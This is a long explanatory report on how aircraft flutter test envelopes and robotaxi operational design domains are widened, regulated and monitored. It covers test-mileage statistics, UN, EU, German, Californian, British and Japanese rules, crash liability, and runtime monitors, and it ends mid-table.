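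NASA used this method on the X-56A, a remotely piloted aircraft with very flexible wings and computers that can suppress flutter by moving the control surfaces. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) reports 31 flights in which the team raised the speed from 60 to 120 knots, in steps of 10 knots until the aircraft came within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed, and 5 knots after that. The team had reason to be cautious because Lockheed Martin had lost a nearly identical aircraft on its first take-off with the flexible wings.

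At each new speed, the control system moved the outer wing flaps back and forth for a quarter of a second. Engineers on the ground estimated the damping ratio from the response and continued only if it was above 0.04 with the computers active. The pilot then tested handling by changing the flight path by up to 10 degrees and banking by up to 45 degrees. After the flight, analysts calculated how much error the control system could tolerate before it became unstable. They retuned it if this margin was too small or looked likely to be too small at the next speed.

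Flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel on board and at 114 knots with a full load. Predictions of the flutter speed from low-speed data alone were far off, but the prediction made 10 knots below it was within 1 knot.

To confirm that the computers were suppressing flutter, the team briefly froze the control surfaces in flight, at first for one oscillation and later for up to three or four. About 2 knots past the flutter speed, the third oscillation came close to the test limits. The team did not repeat this test at higher speeds.

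### Where a straight line misleads

On the X-56A, the body's pitching frequency rose with speed and, at about 100 knots, came close to the wings' bending frequency. The two motions then began to reinforce each other, and the damping of one fell to zero over the next 11 to 14 knots. Damping measured below 100 knots would have given little warning of this. The team's prediction formula also used both frequencies, so it could detect earlier that they were converging.

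Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, calls it questionable to extrapolate damping from one test point to the next, because the true trend may not be a straight line. Extrapolation worked on a KC-135 tanker with modified wingtips, whose damping fell gradually enough for the team to stop in time. It also worked on an F-16 carrying heavy stores, whose oscillations stay limited in size. Pilots could therefore fly safely to zero damping, which they found close to the predicted point. Kehoe doubts that the method would catch a sudden drop between two test points, and he considers the acceleration from one point to the next the most hazardous part of the test.

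A team can also miss flutter by shaking the aircraft too gently. In 1986, testers relied on control movements and ordinary turbulence to shake the Transavia PL12, a light aircraft, and found no flutter. On a later flight in rough weather, the rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. In a 1950s test, small rockets set off flutter 5 knots below a speed at which rudder movements had produced none. Smooth flight at a given speed is therefore weak evidence that the speed is safe, just as a thousand miles on empty roads are little evidence that a robotaxi can handle traffic.

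Because of these uncertainties, the cleared envelope normally ends 15% below the predicted flutter speed. If the prediction is 300 knots, pilots may fly at up to 255 knots.

### Why testers change one variable at a time

NASA's X-59, built to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, first flew in October 2025. According to NASA (2026), it flew at 230 mph (370 km/h) and 12,000 feet on that flight, reached 32,000 feet on 7 April 2026, and reached 43,000 feet and Mach 0.95 in two flights over the following week. The team then flew it lower and slower again to see how it behaved across the range, and reviewed the results in late May. On 5 June, NASA reports, it flew at about Mach 1.1 and 43,400 feet, almost the same altitude as in April, so the main change was the speed. A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*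 (2026).

If the damping falls after a team changes only the speed, the speed is the likely cause, and returning to the previous speed is the obvious way back to safety. Changing the altitude at the same time would make it hard to tell which change was responsible.

Flutter teams apply the same rule to Mach number and the pressure of the oncoming air, which both rise as an aircraft accelerates. They can test high Mach numbers first at high altitude, where the air is thin, and then at higher pressures lower down. At the same Mach number, this pressure is nearly five times as great at sea level as at 37,000 feet.

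The rule fails when the effect of one variable depends on another. The X-56A's flutter speed changed by 3 knots with its fuel load, so a team that tested only with full tanks would have set the limit slightly too high for nearly empty ones. The difference is much larger for some aircraft, especially when they carry external stores.

A shuttle could pass tests at 40 km/h on a dry road and at 10 km/h in the rain, yet be unable to stop safely at 40 km/h in the rain. Three variables with ten values each give 1,000 combinations, and a team that starts from one base point and changes one variable at a time tests only 28 of them. The team therefore needs a model, or experience of earlier failures, to choose which of the other 972 to test.

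### From test drivers to paying passengers

A robotaxi company usually begins with an employee in the driver's seat who can take over. It then tests cars with nobody in that seat and no passengers, so a failure can hurt other road users but not a customer. After that it carries the public, often at first within a small area or with limits on hours, speed and weather.

In 2017, Waymo began testing cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened driverless rides there to the public in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Phoenix was a relatively easy place to start because it has wide streets and little rain.

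In March 2024 California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, allowed Waymo to drive at up to 65 mph (105 km/h) on roads and highways in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports that the company had "no immediate plans" to offer highway service. Waymo did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025.

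On 21 November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles enlarged Waymo's permit area. Until then, it had covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles. The new area covered the entire Bay Area, Sacramento, and nearly all of Southern California as far as the Mexican border. Waymo planned to carry its first riders in San Diego in mid-2026 but gave no timetable for the rest. At the time, it offered driverless rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix.

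Nuro's Californian permits also separated testing from service, allowing its delivery vehicle to go faster in driverless tests than in commercial use.

A flight-test team clears only the conditions that its tests support. A robotaxi permit, however, can cover whole counties where the company has never carried a passenger, so the permit map is poor evidence of where the cars have been shown to work. The company itself controls the gradual expansion by deciding where to start service next.

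Choosing the next step is also harder for the company than for the flight-test team. The team knows that a faster aircraft is generally closer to flutter, but nobody can say in general whether a wet night in Phoenix is closer to a robotaxi's limits than a dry afternoon in San Francisco.

### What 25,000 miles can show

California's 2026 rules set minimum test distances. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to test on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" before it applies for a first deployment permit, and again before it applies to amend the permit's operating conditions. If a given kind of event never happened during the test, the last column of the table gives the highest event rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

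| Vehicle | Application | Minimum test miles | Highest plausible rate after no events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cars and vans | First permit | 50,000 | 1 per 16,700 miles |
| Most cars and vans | Amendment | 25,000 | 1 per 8,300 miles |
| Low-speed vehicle | First permit or amendment | 10,000 | 1 per 3,300 miles |
| Heavy truck | First permit | 500,000 with a driver and 500,000 without | 1 per 167,000 miles for each half |
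| Heavy truck | Amendment | 250,000 | 1 per 83,000 miles |

These rates come from a calculation called the rule of three. Suppose an event happens at an average rate of *p* per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without the event is then:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

Setting this chance to 5% gives *np* ≈ 3, so the highest plausible rate is 3/*n*. For 25,000 miles, that is about one event per 8,300 miles. If the event happens once during the test, this rate rises to about one per 5,300 miles.

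Driving 25,000 miles without a death is far too little evidence to draw useful conclusions about the risk of death. US roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its robotaxis were no deadlier than average, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death. A robotaxi 100 times as deadly as average would still have about a 97% chance of completing 25,000 miles without killing anyone.

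The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. If only 500 of the 25,000 miles are in heavy rain, the bound for heavy rain is one event per 167 miles. California requires tests throughout the domain, but its mileage clause sets no minimum for the part an amendment would add. Miles with a test driver are harder to interpret, because the driver may have prevented a crash the system would have caused.

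For a large operator, 25,000 miles is also very little driving. Waymo reported more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County in late 2025. If the average ride was 5 miles, its cars covered 25,000 miles in less than four hours.

The test reveals more about frequent events. The California DMV requires applicants for a first permit to report collisions and certain braking events from the previous 12 months. For Level 4 and 5 systems, they must also report each time a vehicle became immobilised. A few tens of thousands of miles may contain enough of these events to estimate a rate. For a robotaxi company, these events are the closest equivalent to damping, since they may become more common before anyone is hurt. But they are a much less reliable warning than damping, because a car can brake smoothly for months and still fail to recognise a child in an unusual costume.

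### Borrowing evidence from elsewhere

Companies cannot drive enough miles in every new district, so they also have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California requires an updated safety case for every amendment and allows companies to support it with data from road tests or simulation.

Simulation can supply rare events that are missing from road tests. A developer can run ten thousand versions of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, changing the distance, the light and the pedestrian's speed. The results are only as accurate as the simulated pedestrians and sensors. Although NASA's computer model of the X-56A had 325 variables, the team still checked the aircraft's behaviour at each new speed.

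Scenario coverage addresses a different weakness of mileage, which is that a million easy miles may not include a single test at a flooded junction. Developers divide the operational design domain into kinds of situation and show that they have tested each one. As with the ISO attribute tree, they can cover only situations that somebody has listed.

A company can also use its record from other cities to predict how often its cars will brake suddenly in a new one. For example, its cars might brake suddenly once per 10,000 miles by day and four times per 10,000 miles at night. If 20% of the miles in its home city are at night, the overall rate there is 1.6 per 10,000 miles. If half the miles in the new city will be at night, the predicted rate is 2.5 per 10,000 miles, or about six events in a 25,000-mile test.

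This prediction is justified if the cars use the same sensors and software, each of the two kinds of driving carries the same risk in both cities, and the new city has no important conditions that the old one lacked. The company can check these assumptions by driving the 25,000 miles. If it counts 15 events where it expected six, the new city probably differs in some way, since chance alone would produce that many only about once in 500 tests. The company should then stop expanding and find the cause, as the flutter team did when it measured 0.045. A short local test is therefore much more useful for checking a prediction than for proving safety without prior evidence.

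California accepts out-of-state evidence most explicitly for heavy trucks. Of the 500,000 miles required at each stage before a first permit, up to 400,000 can come from other states, if the manufacturer supplies the reports that California would require for in-state testing. The summary of out-of-state testing must concern an operational design domain that is "the same or comparable". Long, straight desert motorways in Texas and California are plausibly comparable, but miles driven on the Texan ones would provide little evidence about performance in dense winter fog in California's Central Valley.

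Evidence of faults transfers to new places too. In 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove past a stopped school bus. If Waymo counts its good record in Atlanta as evidence for opening in San Diego, it should also count this incident, because San Diego has school buses and the cars there would run similar software. CBS News reports Waymo's claim, based on the company's own data, that its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is evidence about the places and conditions in which the cars drove. It is weaker evidence about freeways or snow if those made up few of the miles driven.

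### When the envelope should shrink

An operator should narrow an envelope when the evidence that justified it no longer applies. This can happen when performance falls below the required minimum, measurements disagree with the prediction, or somebody changes the software or the road. For example, an aircraft with new wings needs new flutter tests even if it has never had a problem.

Flight-test teams set many of their triggers before take-off so that nobody has to decide mid-flight how much damping is enough. On the X-56A, a damping ratio of 0.04 or less was the trigger for stopping the build-up, even though the aircraft was still stable at 0.04. In a crewed test, if an engineer sees flutter begin, they radio the pilot to terminate the test, and the pilot immediately reduces power.

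The publicly known triggers for narrowing a robotaxi's operating envelope are mostly incidents. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company halted driverless service across the country. Cruise returned to Phoenix in 2024 with people at the wheel. Waymo made narrower cuts in 2026, when it withdrew from freeways and, because of flooding, restricted service. Removing one road type or weather condition preserves the rest of the service, but it is safe only if the fault is confined to that condition. A failure to recognise pedestrians, for example, would affect every street.

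California asks companies applying to expand for counts of braking events and immobilised vehicles, but it doesn't set a count that would bar an expansion. Companies may have their own numerical limits, but outsiders can't check them without seeing them. A company could publish its limit before opening a new district. In the imaginary city, it might promise to return to supervised driving after 15 sudden stops in the first 25,000 miles, even if no one was hurt.

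## What legal force does a declared operating domain have?

A robotaxi company that promises to stop expanding after 15 sudden stops can break that promise. A declared domain binds the company more firmly if an authority makes it a condition of approval, or if the company can lose its permit for a false statement about it. The domain can also affect who pays after a crash.

The table compares the main legal systems. The rows for Germany, the UK and Japan describe their schemes for vehicles that drive themselves without a human watching the road.

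| Legal system | Who writes the domain | Who approves it | What the vehicle does at the edge | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer | National approval authority | Hands over to a ready user or stops | Notice to the authority; thresholds for updates are under discussion |
| EU rules on automated parking | Manufacturer | National approval authority | Stops | An assessment under a process set out in the operating manual |
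| California | Manufacturer | State motor vehicle department | Reacts as the manufacturer described in its application | For listed changes, an amendment with an updated safety case and more testing |
| Germany | Manufacturer for the vehicle, its keeper for the area | Federal authority for the vehicle, state authority for the area | Stops in a safe place | Approval of the new area |
| UK | Developer | Transport secretary | Hands over to a user or deals with the situation itself | A varied authorisation |
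| Japan | Applicant | Transport ministry, then a prefectural commission | Stops safely | Permission, except for minor changes |
| US federal law | Manufacturer | Nobody | No specific rule | No specific rule |

### Two UN texts under two treaties

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. They have much the same technical content but belong to different treaties. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports support from carmakers in Canada, China, the EU, the UK, Japan and the US.

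Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty based on type approval. An authority in one country examines a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The GTR belongs to a 1998 treaty that creates common requirements without a common approval, so the US could adopt some of those requirements as standards and let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, reports that China has based a national regulation on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions.

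The vote in June did not immediately bind any manufacturer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force, probably at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of the notification. Even then, a country can opt out by giving notice in time. The US vehicle safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of the GTR into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

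### What the UN rules ask of a manufacturer

The manufacturer describes the operational design domain (ODD), which sets the scope of the safety case. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft GTR requires the manufacturer to show in the safety case that it has validated the system for that scope. If the ODD includes rain at night, the manufacturer needs evidence covering those conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, test tracks and real roads as the permitted sources of evidence, and the manufacturer must combine them.

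The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, commented on the draft in February. The draft required a system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and the Alliance objected that there is no agreed way to measure this. It also objected to a rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", since sensors can miss things and other road users can behave unpredictably. It would prefer a test of unreasonable risk, which the draft also contained. That test is more realistic, but unreasonable risk is no easier to measure.

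The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning the people and procedures that find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life. An auditor might ask who at the company can narrow the ODD after a series of incidents, and how quickly. In remarks reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's delegate told WP.29 that the UN rules rely more on this system, the safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. Approval therefore depends largely on a judgement of the safety case and the manufacturer's organisation.

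Some requirements may be hard to assess. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision on how an authority should assess them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

### At the edge, and afterwards

At the edge of its operational design domain, a system hands control to a ready user or tries to reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition.

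The adopted text seems not to cover a user who has too little time to take over. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group have proposed adding that the system must stop the vehicle itself in that case, so that an unprepared person doesn't have to take control. Another British paper raises questions about what follows an exit from the ODD, including whether the driving feature must switch off. It offers three options for what the vehicle's data recorder should store after some exits.

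After deployment, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. The Alliance considered the draft's thresholds too low, because an injury counted if it needed "medical attention", which might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. But the rules also seem to miss more important events. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a paper in which SAE points out that the text requires no report when a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition but stops in an unsafe place. On that reading, a manufacturer would not have to report a robotaxi just because it stopped across streetcar tracks. The drafting group removed wording about the stopping place from its guidance in July 2026 and agreed to return to cases where the place may have contributed to a collision.

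The guidance explains terms, gives examples of evidence and covers how to describe an ODD, but adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, about two months after Regulation No. 185 could come into force. The working group has also put "ODD description" on its agenda for 2026 to 2029, and any common UN taxonomy of ODD attributes would presumably come from that work. The Alliance sees little benefit in going beyond ISO 34503, but regulators may need stricter definitions to compare companies' claims.

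### Europe approves the vehicle, and Germany also approves the area

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set up the EU's own approval scheme for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers could use it only for small series of up to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins lifting this limit with automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h.

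Under the new rules, a car using a parking system must go straight to a minimal risk condition if it detects damage or misuse. If it only appears to have left the system's ODD, for instance because its location was briefly wrong, it may carry on once it has confirmed that it is inside. A stopped car may leave the minimal risk condition if a person switches it to manual mode and drives it away.

A car park can change while the system is in use, for example when its owner closes a ramp. The operating manual must therefore include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. Even if another company runs the car park, the manufacturer alone is responsible for complying with the rules.

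EU approval concerns the vehicle, and member states still decide where driverless vehicles may run. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, makes this a separate step. The Federal Motor Transport Authority first approves the vehicle. The keeper, usually the company operating the vehicle, then applies to a state authority for approval of a defined operating area. In ISO's terms, the first step concerns the ODD, and the second compares it with the target operational domain, the conditions on the roads where the vehicle will run.

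This division is practical because a federal engineer can judge whether a shuttle's brakes and sensors work in rain, while a state official is more likely to know that one street floods every spring. When the vehicle reaches the edge of the approved area or the limit of what its system can handle, German law requires it to stop in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the system off remotely. An operator needs the state authority's approval to add a street outside the area, even if the vehicle is unchanged.

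### California's certificate

California relies more on the manufacturer's own certification. Under the April 2026 rules, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the manufacturer identifies the ODD and certifies that its vehicles "are designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside it. The department can consult outside experts on the safety case before it decides.

No manufacturer can meet the terms of this certificate if they are read literally, because rain can put a moving vehicle outside its ODD, and the vehicle then has to drive itself at least until it stops. The rules allow for this elsewhere by requiring the manufacturer to describe how the system reacts outside its ODD, such as by handing over to a remote driver, stopping clear of traffic, or driving on to a safer stopping place. A sensible reading is that the vehicle must not start a trip outside the ODD, and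 must end the trip safely if it leaves the ODD on the way.

The application must list the weather, traffic and road conditions that the vehicle cannot reliably handle, and explain how the system recognises bad weather that requires it to stop. The manufacturer also certifies that it keeps its maps up to date as roads change. Otherwise, a permitted street could gradually change into one that nobody had tested the vehicle for.

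Local authorities receive the ODD, a list of every public road the vehicles will use, and the days and times of operation. These rules don't give them the power to approve the area, which German state authorities have. A city that knows about a dangerous junction can warn the company or the department, but it cannot use this procedure to remove the junction from the list.

An application to widen a permit requires an updated safety case, extra test miles and a $3,275 fee. The department can restrict a permit on its own initiative.

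### Britain and Japan

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which each feature may drive the vehicle. The company behind the vehicle becomes its "authorised self-driving entity" and is responsible for how the vehicle drives. For a feature with a user on board, the system must warn the user in good time to take over, keep driving safely while it waits, and handle the situation if the user never does. The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

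Most of this scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward a separate permit scheme for small passenger services without a safety driver, with pilots planned from spring 2026.

In Japan, the transport ministry must first approve the vehicle, as it did for the Eiheiji shuttle. The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, must then permit driverless operation. The operator has to submit a plan for the service and needs new permission for any change to it that isn't minor.

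### The federal gap in the United States

No US federal agency approves an ODD. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, most of which concern physical features such as brakes and lights. A car could meet every applicable standard without anyone in government having read its ODD. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a study of how 81 of the federal standards apply to unusual designs, including vehicles with automated driving systems.

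NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and in July 2026 the agency began a year of public comment on an update. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed chapters cover safety cases, roadworks and remote assistance, among other subjects. None of the listed titles mentions the ODD, although a chapter on driverless deployment could include it. NHTSA also collects crash reports and has applied to renew that programme with lighter reporting requirements. It can require a recall of vehicles with a safety defect, but usually does so after something has gone wrong.

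The GTR would fill this gap only if the US turned it into domestic rules, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that its procedures fit the US system. US safety standards must be objective enough for manufacturers to certify their own compliance. The Alliance argues that reviewing a safety case before deployment is a form of type approval, and that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the staff for it. The Alliance supported adopting the GTR but suggests a documentation rule with audits in place of that review. So the GTR suits self-certifying countries mainly because they can choose which parts to use. The safety case does more than any other part to tie the ODD to evidence, but it may be one of the hardest for these countries to adopt in full.

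### Who answers for a crash?

Suppose heavy rain puts a Level 3 car outside its ODD on a motorway, and two seconds later the car asks its user to take over. The user puts down a book and grips the wheel five seconds later. The car could hit another vehicle before the rain begins, during those five seconds, or after the user takes control.

Before the rain, the car is inside its ODD and the system is driving. In Britain, the injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The user cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. In Germany, the keeper is liable to the injured person without proof of fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. In Japan, the first claim for injuries is also mainly against whoever operates the vehicle for their own benefit. Victims therefore don't have to prove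 what went wrong in the software, though the insurer or the keeper may have to prove it later to recover the money.

California requires the manufacturer to show that it can pay damages for injuries, deaths and property damage caused by its vehicles. This requirement doesn't establish fault, so a court still has to determine liability. A manufacturer that certified its vehicle as safe within the ODD would struggle to argue that an ordinary motorway was too difficult.

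Responsibility is harder to settle during the five seconds allowed for taking over. British law generally protects the user from prosecution until that time has run out. German law requires the user to take over without delay when the system prompts them, and to take over unprompted if obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. A torrential downpour might qualify even if the car had not yet detected it. The user can therefore be at fault for failing to notice that the car has left its ODD, even though the system was supposed to detect this.

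The UN rules don't yet clearly define when a handover initiated by the system begins, as Canada and its partners point out in one of their change requests. Lawyers could therefore disagree about who was driving at a given second, even with an accurate recording. Other change requests would require the system to keep the car under safe control throughout the handover, give up control gradually, and take it back if the user steers dangerously. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, has its own timing requirements.

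A crash outside the ODD does not automatically shift the blame to the user. If the ODD excludes rain and the system drove on because it failed to recognise the rain, that is strong evidence of a defect. If the user deliberately defeated a safeguard to turn the system on in the rain, the user is likely to bear more of the blame, but the manufacturer may still share it if the misuse was easy to foresee. The EU parking rules, for example, require measures against foreseeable misuse by anyone allowed in the car.

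In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, a Level 2 driver assistance system, killed a woman in Florida while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver, and Tesla said it would appeal. A Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road at all times, so the same failure would probably count more heavily against the manufacturer of a Level 3 or 4 system.

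Much of the evidence in future cases will come from documents that regulators require. The Alliance worries that US plaintiffs could obtain safety cases and internal reports and use them against manufacturers, so it wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. Such protection could encourage engineers to write candidly about weak points in an ODD, but it could also prevent an injured person from showing that the company knew about a weak point and kept the affected road in the ODD.

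### Can a manufacturer draw the domain to suit itself?

Since manufacturers write their own ODDs, they could exclude whatever their systems do badly and leave those situations to the user. A narrow ODD can also reduce testing. Under the European Commission's parking rules, the manufacturer selects relevant test scenarios based on its ODD. The approval authority can demand more scenarios, but only ones within the ODD. Several of the standard tests involve an obstacle on or near a ramp, so a system whose ODD excludes ramps would presumably be exempt from them.

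That is reasonable if the system works only in flat car parks. The declaration of the "smallest relevant object" is more troubling, because the manufacturer specifies the smallest vulnerable road user its system can detect and testers use an object of that size. If the declared size were that of a standing child, the tests might never show whether the car would stop for a crawling one. A separate rule requires the system to avoid all collisions with road users in its path. This gives an authority grounds to reject such a declaration, but its staff would have to notice the problem first.

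Narrow domains also have disadvantages for the manufacturer. A parking system that cannot use ramps has fewer buyers, and a robotaxi that stops in every rain shower annoys its passengers. The disadvantage is much smaller for a Level 3 car, because its user drives whenever the system does not. A manufacturer could advertise hands-free motorway driving even if the car returns control to the user at every patch of roadworks. Rules on safe handovers limit the danger of each request without restricting how often the car makes one.

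A manufacturer that wants a larger market may instead declare too broad an ODD. The Alliance replies that a loosely defined ODD increases the manufacturer's own validation burden, which gives it a strong reason to be precise. This is plausible where somebody checks that the evidence covers the whole ODD, but less convincing in California, where Waymo's listed conditions included all rain and fog and the mileage rule sets no minimum for each condition. The Alliance itself claims that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR calls for. If so, a manufacturer could declare a broad ODD without facing much of the validation burden.

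A very broad ODD also makes California's certificate less useful. The manufacturer promises that the vehicle won't drive itself outside its ODD, but if the ODD includes every kind of weather, that promise doesn't restrict driving in any weather. However, if its robotaxi crashes in thick fog, the manufacturer can't say that it never designed the vehicle for fog.

Reporting can show whether an ODD is too broad or too narrow if it covers the right events. Frequent crashes in fog would suggest that an ODD that includes fog is too broad. An ODD that is too narrow would cause frequent handovers and stops, many of them harmless, so a system that reports only injuries and failed stops would miss most of the evidence. California's reports of immobilised vehicles already cover some of these stops. The UN working group's agenda for the next phase includes "leading metrics", which count warning signs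 before anyone is hurt. The number of ODD exits per thousand kilometres would be a useful first metric.

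## How can a system tell that it is leaving its bounds?

A manufacturer can count a vehicle's ODD exits only if the vehicle detects them, and the vehicle must detect an approaching exit early enough to hand over control or stop. Its monitor measures each declared attribute or infers it from other data, estimates how wrong the value could be, and predicts how long the vehicle has before it reaches the boundary. The vehicle then warns someone, drives more cautiously, hands over control or stops.

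Take the imaginary bus whose ODD allows up to 7.6 mm of rain per hour. Its rain sensor reads 6.4 mm/h, could be wrong by 0.6 either way, and has been rising by 0.3 mm/h every minute. If *L* is the limit, *x* the reading, *u* the largest likely error and *r* the rate of rise, the time left is:

*t* = (*L* − *x* − *u*) / *r*

This gives 2 minutes, or 4 if the bus ignores the possible error. If the next safe stopping place is 90 seconds away, the bus has half a minute to decide.

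The formula works for conditions that change gradually, but it fails if the bus drives out of a tunnel into a cloudburst, because the earlier readings showed no trend. For fixed features, such as the end of a motorway, the bus can get the remaining distance from a map and divide it by its speed to estimate the time left.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this kind of timing to cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h, while a driver stays ready to take over. When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, which combines a visual warning with a sound or vibration and must intensify within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but except after a severe failure, it may not begin stopping until at least 10 seconds after the demand started.

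At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres in a second and 361 metres in 10 seconds. During the automatic stop, the system should normally aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². If *v* is the speed in metres per second, the whole sequence takes a distance of:

*d* = 10*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4)

That comes to 524 metres, of which braking takes 163.

The regulation treats a motorway exit on the car's route as a planned event. The system has to warn the driver early enough that the car would stop before the exit even if the driver never responded. At a steady 130 km/h, the warning has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. The exit is already on the map, so no sensor has to detect it from that distance.

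Roadworks, missing lane markings and bad weather are unplanned events, so the system issues the demand as soon as it detects them. If its sensors have a range of 200 metres, a car travelling at 130 km/h reaches the roadworks after 5.5 seconds, 4.5 seconds before the 10-second handover period ends. The regulation requires the system to keep operating during that time. It may slow the car, but to take 10 seconds to cover the 200 metres, it would have to brake at about 3.2 m/s² from the start and would reach the roadworks at 14 km/h, with motorway traffic behind it.

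The same sensor's 200-metre range is long enough for the car to stop. Braking takes 163 metres, which leaves 37 metres, or about a second, for the system to react. A car with this sensor can therefore avoid hitting a barrier at the roadworks, but it cannot give its driver 10 seconds to take over before it gets there. To fit both the full handover period and the stop into 200 metres, it would have to drive at no more than about 60 km/h, which is also the speed limit in the regulation's original version.

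A sudden exit can therefore leave the system driving outside its declared bounds for several seconds. Its developers need to test it somewhat beyond those bounds, or set the bounds far enough inside what it can handle.

The 10-second rule comes from the version that took effect in January 2023, and countries are still proposing amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a British proposal from May 2026 that would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the approval authority. The summary lists no change to the 10-second rule.

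### Can a camera recognise the conditions?

A car can measure its speed directly, but it has to infer many other attributes from camera images. Training a separate detector for each would take a lot of work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which interpret images and text, could infer these attributes without special training.

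They collected 2,320 photographs of 232 conditions, ten of each, covering road markings, signs, scenery, weather and problems such as illegible signs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 73% of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o 72%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 67% and the smaller Molmo-72B 45%.

The prompt made a large difference. GPT-4o recognised 40% of the conditions when it received all 232 in one list. It recognised 73% with five separate prompts, each covering one category and including instructions to reason step by step. It recognised 22% when it had to identify the type of road first and then choose only from conditions expected there. A mistake about the type of road could rule out the correct answer.

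Even the best-scoring model failed to recognise more than a quarter of the conditions, although the photographs were mostly taken in daytime and selected to show them clearly. Getting several views of the same faded marking from a moving car might not help, because a model that misreads one view may well misread the next. Ünal and colleagues consider the result insufficient for using a model alone as an on-board sensor. They see more promise in using models to check routes in advance, when people can correct the errors. Newer models may do better than these four, which date from 2024 and 2025.

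The photographs had one label each, so this test could not measure false alarms. A second test used street images of objects that were more common and easier to recognise. Gemini found 98% of them, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, and 18% of its detections were wrong. A false detection could make a car stop unnecessarily in dense traffic, so the model that finds the most objects is not necessarily the safest.

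### Three kinds of monitor

A vehicle can recognise every declared attribute correctly and still misinterpret a camera image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of monitor. An ODD monitor compares declared attributes with their limits. An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs of error in the AI model, such as low confidence or unusual internal values.

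They apply all three monitors to software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The table gives invented cases in which only one monitor raises the alarm.

| Situation | ODD monitor | Out-of-distribution monitor | Out-of-model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, but the approach is 5 degrees to one side | Rejects: the limit is 4 degrees | Passes: the image looks familiar | Passes: the internal values look normal |
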